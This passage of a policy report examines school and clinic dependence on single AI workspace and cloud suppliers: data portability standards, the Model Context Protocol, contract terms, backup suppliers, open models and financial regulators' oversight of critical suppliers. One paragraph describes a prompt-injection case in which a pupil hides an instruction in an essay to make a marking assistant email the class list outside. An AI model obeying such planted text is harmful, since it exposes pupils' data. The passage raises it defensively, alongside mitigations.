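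On 19 November the regulator began asking developers about these problems, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). Its questions cover the permissions that control who can open what, and Kubernetes, widely used open-source software for running programs across many servers. After the fees were removed, the remaining difficulty in switching was mostly the work of rebuilding permissions and adapting programs. A school leaving an AI workspace would have similar work to do.

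Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, argued that voluntary arrangements outside the formal regime "will not provide real impact", according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. He competes with Microsoft and Amazon, and his criticism is a little too strong, because both companies promised to write the free and at-cost transfers into customers' contracts, which customers can enforce. But neither company has to make the next round of improvements, and the CMA said in March that the effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen". It plans another review in spring 2027 and could still open a formal investigation.

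### What school standards carry

Schools already have good standards for a few narrow jobs. Most come from 1EdTech, a nonprofit whose members include software companies and schools.

| Standard | What it moves | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Tools Interoperability (LTI) | A pupil's identity, role and course when a tool opens; the score when the pupil finishes | The tool's content and settings, and most of the reasoning behind a mark |
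| OneRoster | Class lists, teachers, enrolments and, where the school sets it up, grades | Lesson plans, drafts and messages |
| Common Cartridge | A course's pages, quizzes and links | Pupils' work and marks |

When a pupil clicks on a quiz in Canvas, LTI lets Canvas send the quiz company a signed message with her identity, course and role as a pupil. The quiz opens without another login, and the company later sends back her score, perhaps with a short comment. With OneRoster, a pupil who joins the class on Tuesday can appear in the quiz tool on Wednesday without anyone typing her name.

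A school can therefore replace one quiz tool with another fairly easily. The new tool receives the same pupil data and returns the same kind of score, so the gradebook works as before. The old tool's question bank may be hard to move, but tools that support QTI, another 1EdTech standard, can exchange questions.

These standards work well for quizzes because a quiz has a clear beginning and end. Tasks in an AI workspace depend more on earlier work. When the workspace marks an essay, it may use Monday's plan, the teacher's correction from last month and its notes on the class, and transferring only the score to another tool would leave all of this out. OneRoster could still give a workspace class lists so that teachers don't have to upload them, but only in a district that has approved the use of pupils' data.

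### What an AI workspace would let a teacher move

The companies' current export terms differ considerably, and some parts of a workspace are technically harder to move than others.

| | Export | Live exchange | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson files | Usually, as Word or PDF files | Yes, from a shared drive | Yes |
| Chat history | Often, as a data file | No common method | A new assistant can read old chats but not resume them |
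| Memory | Sometimes, as text | No common method | A new assistant can use the facts but may weigh them differently |
| Custom assistants | By copying the instructions | No common method | Possible after testing |
| Connectors | Only a list of them | Yes, through an open protocol | Often, after new approvals |

Dorri and Zwick help to explain why memory is difficult to move between suppliers. They distinguish what a model has learned in its weights from what a service stores separately, such as logs and user profiles. What a workspace remembers about a particular teacher is normally stored separately, so the supplier could hand it over. But they also say that an AI's memory is powerful partly because it can combine details from many conversations, which they call integration. An exported file might record that a class finds source analysis hard and that the teacher dislikes group work, but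 it doesn't contain the old system's way of deciding which of those facts matters for a particular lesson.

Keeping a copy of past conversations also helps in a dispute. If a customer contests a decision, the company can cite years of archived conversations, while a customer without a copy has no comparable record. A teacher whose district questions how she marked a set of essays could be in the same position if only the workspace kept the history. Exporting her chats gives her evidence, even if she never changes supplier.

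### What the Model Context Protocol makes replaceable

Many connectors use the open Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and handed to a foundation under the Linux Foundation a year later. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also support it.

A company that wants AI assistants to use its product runs an MCP server, a program that lists what the product can do. A slide-making service might list "create a presentation" and "find a template", with the details each needs. The assistant reads the list, chooses an action, sends the request and gets the result. Because the messages use a standard format, the same server can work with Claude, ChatGPT or another assistant.

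A shared protocol saves more work as the number of products grows. If five assistants each needed a custom link to each of nine classroom tools, the companies would have to build and maintain 45 links. With the protocol, they would add support for it to five assistants and build one server for each tool, for a total of 14 pieces of work. A small company can then reach every assistant's users without negotiating five separate projects.

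MCP makes the assistant fairly easy to replace as far as its connections go. The tool is harder to replace because the protocol sets the form of a request but not its meaning. Two gradebooks might both follow the protocol, though one has an "enter mark" action that takes a number out of 100 and the other asks for a letter grade and a comment. A good assistant can usually work out the difference, but a scheduled task that has run without problems for a year still needs checking after the switch.

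A new connection doesn't carry over the old permissions, memory or saved chats. An open protocol also doesn't guarantee that a rival grading tool will receive any essays, because the assistant's maker still decides which tools it calls.

Amazon's support for MCP can make it easier to switch AI suppliers while keeping customers' work on AWS. One of its products can send requests to models from different suppliers, which makes it easier to drop any one of them. Amazon also gives any compatible AI agent access to more than 15,000 AWS operations through an MCP server, but what the agent builds still runs on AWS. A district technician with a dozen agent-built programs there could replace the agent in an afternoon, but moving the programs to another cloud could take months.

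AI should shorten some of that work. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the effort of switching "at least to a degree", and both cloud companies offer agents that help customers move. A technician could have an agent rewrite the dozen programs for another cloud, though somebody would still have to test that parents get the right messages.

### Privacy, security and frozen designs

Wider access gives thieves and dishonest companies more ways to obtain patient records. In January 2026 Epic and several hospital groups sued Health Gorilla, a company that connects others to health-record networks, along with several other firms. Such a network lets an emergency doctor check a new patient's allergies, for example. The plaintiffs allege that some of the firms obtained nearly 300,000 patients' records by pretending to treat those patients. Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing.

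The case also makes the complaints about Epic harder to judge, because a supplier that cuts off a customer may be protecting patients, hindering a rival, or doing both. Under the exceptions in American law, a company that refuses access for security reasons has to point to a specific risk and treat similar requests alike. This test is sensible, but somebody has to investigate each refusal, and for years nobody brought a case.

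Connectors add a risk that older data links didn't have. Suppose a pupil hides a line of text in an essay telling the marking assistant to email the class list to an outside address. An assistant that can open the class list and send email might do it if it mistakes the pupil's text for an instruction, while one that only reads essays couldn't. Moving to a different supplier wouldn't remove the danger. The teacher can reduce it by giving the assistant no access to email or by approving every message herself, though this loses some of the convenience that made the workspace attractive.

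Under the Data Act, suppliers don't have to compromise security or disclose trade secrets to help a customer switch. Some protection of this kind is necessary, but it also gives reluctant suppliers two plausible reasons to refuse. How much the Act helps customers therefore depends on how closely regulators examine those reasons.

Standards can also lock in a design too early. The first version of MCP, released in 2024, had no standard way to check whether a user had permission to reach a remote tool. A revision in March 2025 added one. A law requiring the 2024 version would have spread the gap to every product and made it slower to fix. The Data Act partly avoids this by leaving the details to technical bodies and requiring standards that allow for "technical advances and the inclusion of new functions".

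Lawmakers can also require a complete export without naming a format, as the American rules do for a hospital's full records. This lets suppliers keep changing their designs, but whoever receives the file has to work out what each field means and write a program to load it. A hospital can pay specialists to do that, but a school with one part-time technician would get much more from a common format, even an old-fashioned one.

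## What each governance option can and cannot fix

The six ways a single platform can fail have different causes, and most available remedies address only two or three of them. For example, a common export format would help a school switch suppliers, but it wouldn't help a teacher whose workspace goes down on a Monday morning.

| Option | Worse terms | Outage | Breach | Supplier exit | Shared error | Lost skill |
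|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Strong: a price cap binds the supplier | Weak: a refund doesn't bring back a lesson | Partial: faster warning, less data kept | Partial: exports help, but a bankrupt firm has no staff to assist | Weak: can require notice of a new model | None: binds the supplier, not the teacher |
| Second supplier | Partial: makes a threat to leave believable | Strong, if the two share no cloud or network | Negative, if both hold pupils' data | Strong: staff have somewhere to go | Partial: catches errors the models don't share | None: AI still does the work |
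| Open-weight or public service | Strong: nobody can reprice a downloaded model | Partial: local servers fail too | Mixed: data stays local, and so does the job of guarding it | Partial: the model survives, but somebody must run it | Weak: users of one open model share its errors | None: AI still does the work |
| Oversight of suppliers | Weak: covers resilience, not price | Partial: inspectors can find weak points | Partial: inspectors can check security | Partial: gives early warning, not money | Weak: checks that a service runs, not that it is right | None: looks only at suppliers |
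| Competition law | Partial: keeps rivals alive, but slowly | Weak: helps only customers who use a rival | Weak: rivals can have the same flaws | Partial: leaves more firms to move to | Weak: rival models make similar errors | None: more choice of AI, same habits |
| Data-exchange law | Partial: makes leaving cheaper | Weak: nobody can export from a dead service | Mixed: easier access for thieves too | Partial: files move, the set-up often doesn't | Weak: makes a second checker easier to add | None: moves data, not know-how |
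| Professional duties | Weak: staff who can cope unaided can refuse a bad deal | Strong: work goes on by hand | Weak: careful staff upload less | Partial: buys time to choose a replacement | Partial: skilled people notice and report errors | Strong: regular practice keeps skills up |

These ratings are judgements based on the cases. No option in the table is rated strong against breaches or shared errors. Only professional duties address lost skill, because a teacher who has stopped marking gets out of practice just as quickly when the supplier is well regulated.

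### Terms worth putting in a contract

A contract is the quickest formal remedy, since a district can ask for better terms the next time it signs. Six would be particularly useful with an AI workspace:

- Tested export: once a year the supplier hands over everything the district has stored, including uploaded files, memory and saved instructions, and the district checks that it can open the copy.
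- Price notice and a cap: the supplier gives 12 months' notice of any charge, because districts budget a year ahead, and accepts a limit on yearly increases.
- Defaults off: new features and new uses of data stay off until the district turns them on, except for security fixes.
- Breach notice: the supplier reports a suspected breach within a fixed time, such as 72 hours, and follows up with whose records the intruder took.
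- Escrow: an independent company keeps a copy of the source code or the data, and releases it to the customer if the supplier fails.
- Exit help: the supplier keeps the service running for a set period after notice, such as six months, and answers the new supplier's technical questions.

The price cap matters more than the notice. A year's notice gives a district time to leave, but leaving still costs $400 a teacher in the earlier example, so the supplier can charge more than a rival.

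Source code escrow suits ordinary software that a customer's own technicians could run. It would have done little for the Los Angeles school district, which already had the rights to its chatbot Ed but lacked the people to operate it. A supplier also cannot put a model in escrow if it only rents that model from another company. A current copy of the district's files, held by someone other than the supplier, is cheaper and more useful, though that additional copy must also be protected.

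Suppliers will resist some of this, because a company that updates one shared product for everybody doesn't want to manage different exceptions for 500 districts. Because of the $100 limit on Anthropic's liability, the company would owe almost nothing in damages for breaking a promise on a free account. A district that wants an enforceable promise may have to pay for the product, or at least negotiate a higher limit.

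### What districts ask for now

Districts mostly ask about privacy. *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Allentown, Pennsylvania, requires that all user-generated data and chat logs remain the district's exclusive property and that suppliers state they won't sell student data or train models on it. New York City also bans training on student data and makes suppliers disclose what their AI tools can do. Pennsylvania's education department tells schools to find out who controls the data, collect only what they need, and keep a person involved when AI helps with grading or discipline. Chicago blocks unapproved AI products from its network.

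None of the demands Sequeira describes concerns price, outages, changes of model or help with leaving. Allentown's rule comes closest, because a district that owns its chat logs can insist on getting them back, but ownership doesn't determine the format or deadline for their return. Irfan (2026), in *Don't Sign an AI Contract for Your District Without Asking These Questions*, says suppliers should give schools clear written answers. That is good advice, provided the contract includes those answers.

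The 16-state agreement OpenAI announced in August 2026 has the same gap. It uses a standard contract from the Student Data Privacy Consortium, a group that writes common privacy terms for schools. The states include Texas, New York, Illinois and Ohio, and a separate agreement covers California. The contract sets out who owns pupils' data, what the supplier may do with it, and when the supplier must report a breach or delete the records. It leaves the price after June 2028, the reliability of the service and the retirement of models to OpenAI's ordinary terms.

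States could also add a page to the form their districts already use, covering data exports, notice of price changes and help with leaving the platform. Suppliers would still have one document to sign instead of thousands.

#### Why small buyers do badly alone

Mark Schneider of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Sequeira that suppliers always know more than districts do. Carol Birks, superintendent of Allentown, a large district that has built up its own expertise, said the whole burden of these decisions falls on the individual district. Sequeira also cites an Instructure report that put the number of digital tools available in the average district at 3,001, though students and educators used only four on average. The count comes from tools people opened through Canvas, so it probably misses some. Still, it suggests that a district could focus on negotiating contracts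 for the handful of tools its teachers would miss within a day, since it can't negotiate all 3,001.

Joint negotiation saves work. If 500 districts each spent 40 hours on the same contract, they would use 20,000 hours. A shared team could spend ten times as long as any one district, 400 hours, and still save 98% of the total. It could also threaten to walk away more credibly than a single district could. But a ready-made agreement with one supplier steers every district to that supplier, so states should offer the same terms to several. California's student privacy alliance keeps a searchable list of the suppliers that have signed its agreement.

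The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) argues that states and the US Department of Education can act through purchasing and oversight powers they already have, so states may not need new laws. Suppliers prefer to make their own promises. In *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, Keierleber reports that Microsoft made voluntary safety and privacy commitments amid campaigns to ban AI in schools, and that some observers think they don't go far enough. A district can get more out of such a pledge by copying its wording into the contract.

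### The price of a second supplier

A second supplier helps most when the first one goes offline, goes bankrupt or falls under a government ban. The subscription may be the smallest expense, since two of the workspaces for teachers are currently free, but somebody also has to approve the backup, connect it and practise using it.

Take a district of 1,000 teachers who each rely on a workspace for a tenth of their working time, with an hour worth $40. The district could have every teacher practise on the backup for two hours a year, or only 50 teachers who would help the rest in a crisis. With invented but plausible figures, the two plans compare like this:

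| | All teachers practise | 50 teachers practise |
|---|---|---|
| Practice time | $80,000 a year | $4,000 a year |
| Approval and testing | $20,000 a year | $20,000 a year |
| Time saved in ordinary outages (7.2 hours a year) | $28,800 | None |
| Time saved in a four-week outage | $640,000 | $480,000, if everyone is working again after a week |
| Worth it if a four-week outage happens at least | Once in 9 years | Once in 20 years |

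The smaller plan looks better unless long outages are common. Both columns overstate the backup's value, because teachers can also plan on paper during an outage, and because a backup that shares a network company with the main service may fail at the same time. A bank or hospital would reach a different answer, since an hour's outage would do far more harm there. Alexander (2026) reports in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* that firms that settle financial trades are under pressure to use more than one cloud company. The payments firm Form3 already runs its services on several clouds.

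The backup may also pay for itself in bargaining. In the earlier example, cutting switching time by three-quarters lowered the extra price the present supplier could charge by about $100 per teacher per year. For 1,000 teachers, that is $100,000 a year, the full cost of the larger plan. The gain is real only if the practice saves that much time and the supplier would otherwise have raised its price.

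A district can set up a backup in a few months. It should keep pupils' data out of the backup until it has to switch over, because otherwise a breach at either company could expose the data. The most likely opponents are finance officers, teachers who don't want another login, and a main supplier that offers a discount for exclusive use.

### Whether one model can replace another

A backup is more useful if AI models are interchangeable, and the evidence from 2026 on whether they are is mixed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites an estimate that moving work from closed models to open ones would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy. The estimate is based on data from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens (short pieces of text)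 there and cost an average of $1.86 per million, while open models cost $0.23 per million and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance.

The paper takes this to mean that customers pay for reliability and integration, and to avoid the cost of moving. Switching costs probably explain less of it than the paper suggests, because OpenRouter makes changing models unusually easy. Its customers may have wanted the last 10% of performance. For a programmer whose agent has to get 30 steps right in a row, a slightly better model can be worth eight times the price. The $25 billion is therefore an upper limit on what lock-in costs these users, and the real cost is probably well below it.

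On OpenRouter, the share of traffic carried by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in one week of January 2026 to 23% in one week of July. Their traffic still nearly tripled over those six months, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, so customers as a group were adding other models faster than they were dropping these. The 2025 and 2026 figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they make it hard to conclude that developers are stuck.

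The saving is smaller for the most capable models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, came close to the best closed models of the time. Running a standard set of tests cost 29% less on K3 than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 produced text at about half the speed.

None of these figures describes teachers. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, who can test two models on the same task and switch by changing a setting. A teacher who switches also has to move her files, saved memory and permissions, and may find that the new model writes to parents in a tone she dislikes. A lesson-planning company can replace its model much more easily than a school can replace its workspace. That is a reason to require a backup model in the company's contract.

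### Open models and public services

An open-weight model protects a customer against price rises as well as forced retirement, but it doesn't come with a service to run it. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of releasing K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Other companies with enough hardware could run such a model, but a school could not. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each its weights fill 1.4 terabytes, about 175 times the memory of an 8-gigabyte laptop. OpenAI and Google also publish much smaller open models that can run on a good home computer, but their output is of lower quality.

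A downloaded model also comes with no support line and no vendor that accepts legal liability. For most schools, the practical way to use an open model is to contract with a company that hosts it. If that company fails or raises its price, another can run the same model, and the teacher's saved instructions should work much as before. This is an advantage over closed models, which are often available only from their makers or a few approved cloud providers.

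England has a publicly run lesson-planning assistant, Aila, made by Oak National Academy, a public body. The government, rather than an investor, decides how long it stays free. But Aila ran on an OpenAI model when it launched in 2024, so the public owned the tool and its curriculum materials but depended on a private company for the model that generated the text. Oak could switch models without asking teachers to change tools, which is most of what a school would want from a public service. However, a government can also cut the budget, and a single national service would still be a single point of failure.

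Some organisations may prefer to build their own tools with AI coding agents. In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, a conceptual paper, Klotz (2026) argues that this replaces dependence on a software supplier with dependence on the AI companies behind the agents. Klotz also cites an old rule of thumb that running and maintaining software makes up 60–80% of its lifetime cost. If writing a program accounts for 30% and AI makes that part 80% cheaper, the total falls by only 24%. Agents now do maintenance too, so the saving may be larger, but a school would still need someone responsible for fixing its home-made gradebook when it fails. Klotz expects organisations to keep buying regulated and critical systems, and schools' official records systems probably belong in that group.

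Specialist companies that sell similar tools will be among the opponents of public services, and they can fairly complain about competing with a free product. A hosted open model could be ready within months, while a public service needs a budget and a team and would probably take a few years.

### How financial regulators oversee critical suppliers

Finance has gone furthest in supervising suppliers directly. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* describes a cloud outage in October 2025 that affected many financial firms at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, and the UK's critical third parties regime let regulators question a technology company even though it isn't a bank.

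In the EU, financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use those registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They look at how many firms depend on a supplier, whether it supports important work, and how easily another company could replace it. A supplier can object before the final decision. In the UK, the Treasury decides, and Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* says a supplier gets three months to respond, after which the Treasury has up to three months to decide.

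| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three financial authorities | The Treasury, usually on a regulator's recommendation |
| Designated by early December 2026 | 19 companies | Nine companies |
| Main powers | Demand documents, inspect, recommend changes | Demand information, assess resilience, make and enforce rules |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |

Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg are on both the EU and UK lists of critical third parties. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) also includes IBM, SAP, Accenture, the data-centre company Equinix and the telephone companies Deutsche Telekom and Orange. The UK began with four cloud suppliers in July 2026. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

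OpenAI and Anthropic may also come under direct EU supervision. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference on 2 December said AI developers would probably meet the EU's criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in entering the system, but there is no timetable. DORA lets a supplier apply for designation, and a company that wants to sell to banks may well find having a supervisor useful.

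#### What the regulators can demand

DORA gives each designated supplier a lead overseer, which can recommend changes to security, subcontracting and contract terms that might create a single point of failure. If a supplier withholds information, obstructs an inspection or doesn't report on what it has fixed, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. For a company with sales of €100 billion a year, that is up to €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months.

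The same penalty doesn't apply to a supplier that openly declines to follow a recommendation. The regulators can put pressure on its customers instead, and if a supplier opposes an inspection, banks may be ordered to end their contracts with it. That threat matters most when a bank has no substitute for the supplier, but it is also weakest then, because the bank would suffer as much as the supplier. Inspections outside the EU also need the supplier's consent, and the local authority must not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud companies, and the same doubts would apply to American AI developers.

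British regulators have a firmer power because they can make and enforce rules for designated suppliers, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. These suppliers must also communicate openly and promptly with regulators and customers during a major incident (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). Such a rule could have helped American universities in May 2026, when Canvas displayed a notice about scheduled maintenance during an attack.

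It is too early to say whether either system prevents outages. The first annual report under DORA attributes a third of technology failures to suppliers, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). On that figure, even perfect oversight of suppliers would leave the other two-thirds. Oversight also concentrates on keeping services running and secure. According to European Central Bank research summarised in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026), relying on a few AI suppliers exposes firms to shared risks even when they use the technology for different tasks. For example, a model could misjudge the same kind of borrower at 50 banks without any downtime.

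### A version for schools or clinics

Schools and clinics would first need a register like the banks'. When Canvas was breached, some American states didn't know which of their school districts used it. A useful register would list each supplier, the tasks it supports, and the model, cloud and network behind it. Suppliers would have to fill in the model, cloud and network details because customers usually can't.

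An authority would then have to decide which tasks cannot wait. A claims clearinghouse would qualify under any reasonable test, because doctors went unpaid within weeks of losing one. A lesson planner probably wouldn't qualify today, since teachers can still plan without it, but that would change if the planner began to hold official records or mark public exams. Health care therefore has the stronger case for going first. Schools could begin with student records and learning management systems before AI workspaces.

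The authority would also need technical staff and the legal power to compel a supplier to respond. In the United States, states largely control education, and 50 separate regimes would be expensive for everyone. Even in finance, where regulators cooperate closely, Bloomberg's European director has asked for "a coherent global approach". A group of states could share one team of inspectors, much as they share a privacy agreement.

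Small customers would need more help than banks get. Under both financial regimes, firms remain responsible for checking their own suppliers and planning for failures. A large bank has a department for that, while a small district may have one part-time technician. A school regime would therefore have to publish tested fallback plans, not just require customers to have them.

Schools already get a little protection from the financial rules. Before an EU overseer makes a recommendation, the supplier has 30 days to show how the recommendation would affect customers outside finance. A university that uses the same cloud as a bank might benefit from this, though it takes no part in the discussion.

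Supervision takes time and money. The UK law dates from 2023, the detailed rules took effect in January 2025 and the first designations followed in July 2026. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If suppliers to schools had to pay for supervision, they would probably pass some of the cost on to districts.

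### Practice without the platform

A school can start practising for an outage next term without anybody's permission. On an ordinary school day, it could tell teachers that the workspace is unavailable and see what work stops. Staff may find that the only list of parents' phone numbers is in that workspace. A clinic could send a few real claims through its backup clearinghouse every three months to check that the connection still works.

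Keeping up skills takes longer than one drill. In the English trial, Aila saved teachers about 49 minutes a week. A teacher who planned without AI in one week out of every six would give up about five hours of that saving in a 36-week year, or an average of eight minutes a week. One in six is a guess, because no trial has tested how much unaided practice teachers need. The colonoscopy studies didn't test this for doctors either.

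Skilled users can also catch errors that a supplier has missed. Janice Mak of Arizona State University told Sequeira about a middle-school teacher who tried an AI tool and found that it misread or unfairly penalised pupils still learning English. The pupils spotted the bias, and the teacher used it in a lesson on how AI systems learn.

A district can also introduce AI in some classrooms and not others. Sumner County in Tennessee tried a reading tool in one sixth-grade class for five days and then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms. While the other half work without the tool, the district can compare the two groups to see what it adds, and it still has teachers who know how to teach without it.

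Unions and professional bodies could make these habits normal. A union can bargain for paid time to practise, the right to overrule an AI mark, and a say before the district changes suppliers. It can also collect error reports from members who would not think to write to the supplier. A certifying body could require new teachers to plan and mark a full unit unaided, though such a rule may take years to pass.

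Both kinds of organisation need some independence from the suppliers. The American Federation of Teachers, for example, should let members with no part in its OpenAI-backed training academy judge the company's products. Districts adopt these tools to save time, and some will object to spending any of it on practice. Some teachers will object too, especially if the practice is added to a full week.

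### The case against acting early

Competition and data-exchange laws are the only options here that can change the market for everyone, but they work slowly and leave gaps. Slack waited five years for Microsoft's commitments on Teams, and the EU's Data Act doesn't cover moving the set-up a teacher has built to another platform.

Opponents argue that rules made this early would protect the companies already in the lead. They have a point about fixed costs. A $200,000 yearly audit costs $20 per district for a supplier with 10,000 districts and $4,000 per district for a start-up with 50. Rules that apply only above a certain size avoid most of this problem, and both financial regimes target only the most important suppliers. But a cautious school board may still prefer a supplier that a regulator inspects, even though the FCA says designation isn't the same as authorisation. That preference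 could be one reason AI companies are interested in joining such regimes.

The other objection is that rules would make a single workspace less useful, which might be true of forced separation. A teacher who had to choose, connect and pay for a separate planner, grader and messaging tool would be back to copying marks between them. But teachers who are happy with the built-in grader lose nothing if the platform must also let a rival grader read the essays and return the marks. They also lose nothing if the platform must provide a tested export or keep a feature off until the district wants it.

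Waiting also makes switching harder, because people store more work in a system over time, as happened with Teams while Slack waited for a decision. With teachers' workspaces, a district can still ask for an export clause before it has much to export. Both free periods end in the summer of 2028, so districts have about 18 months to get a price cap in writing while the suppliers are still competing to sign them up.
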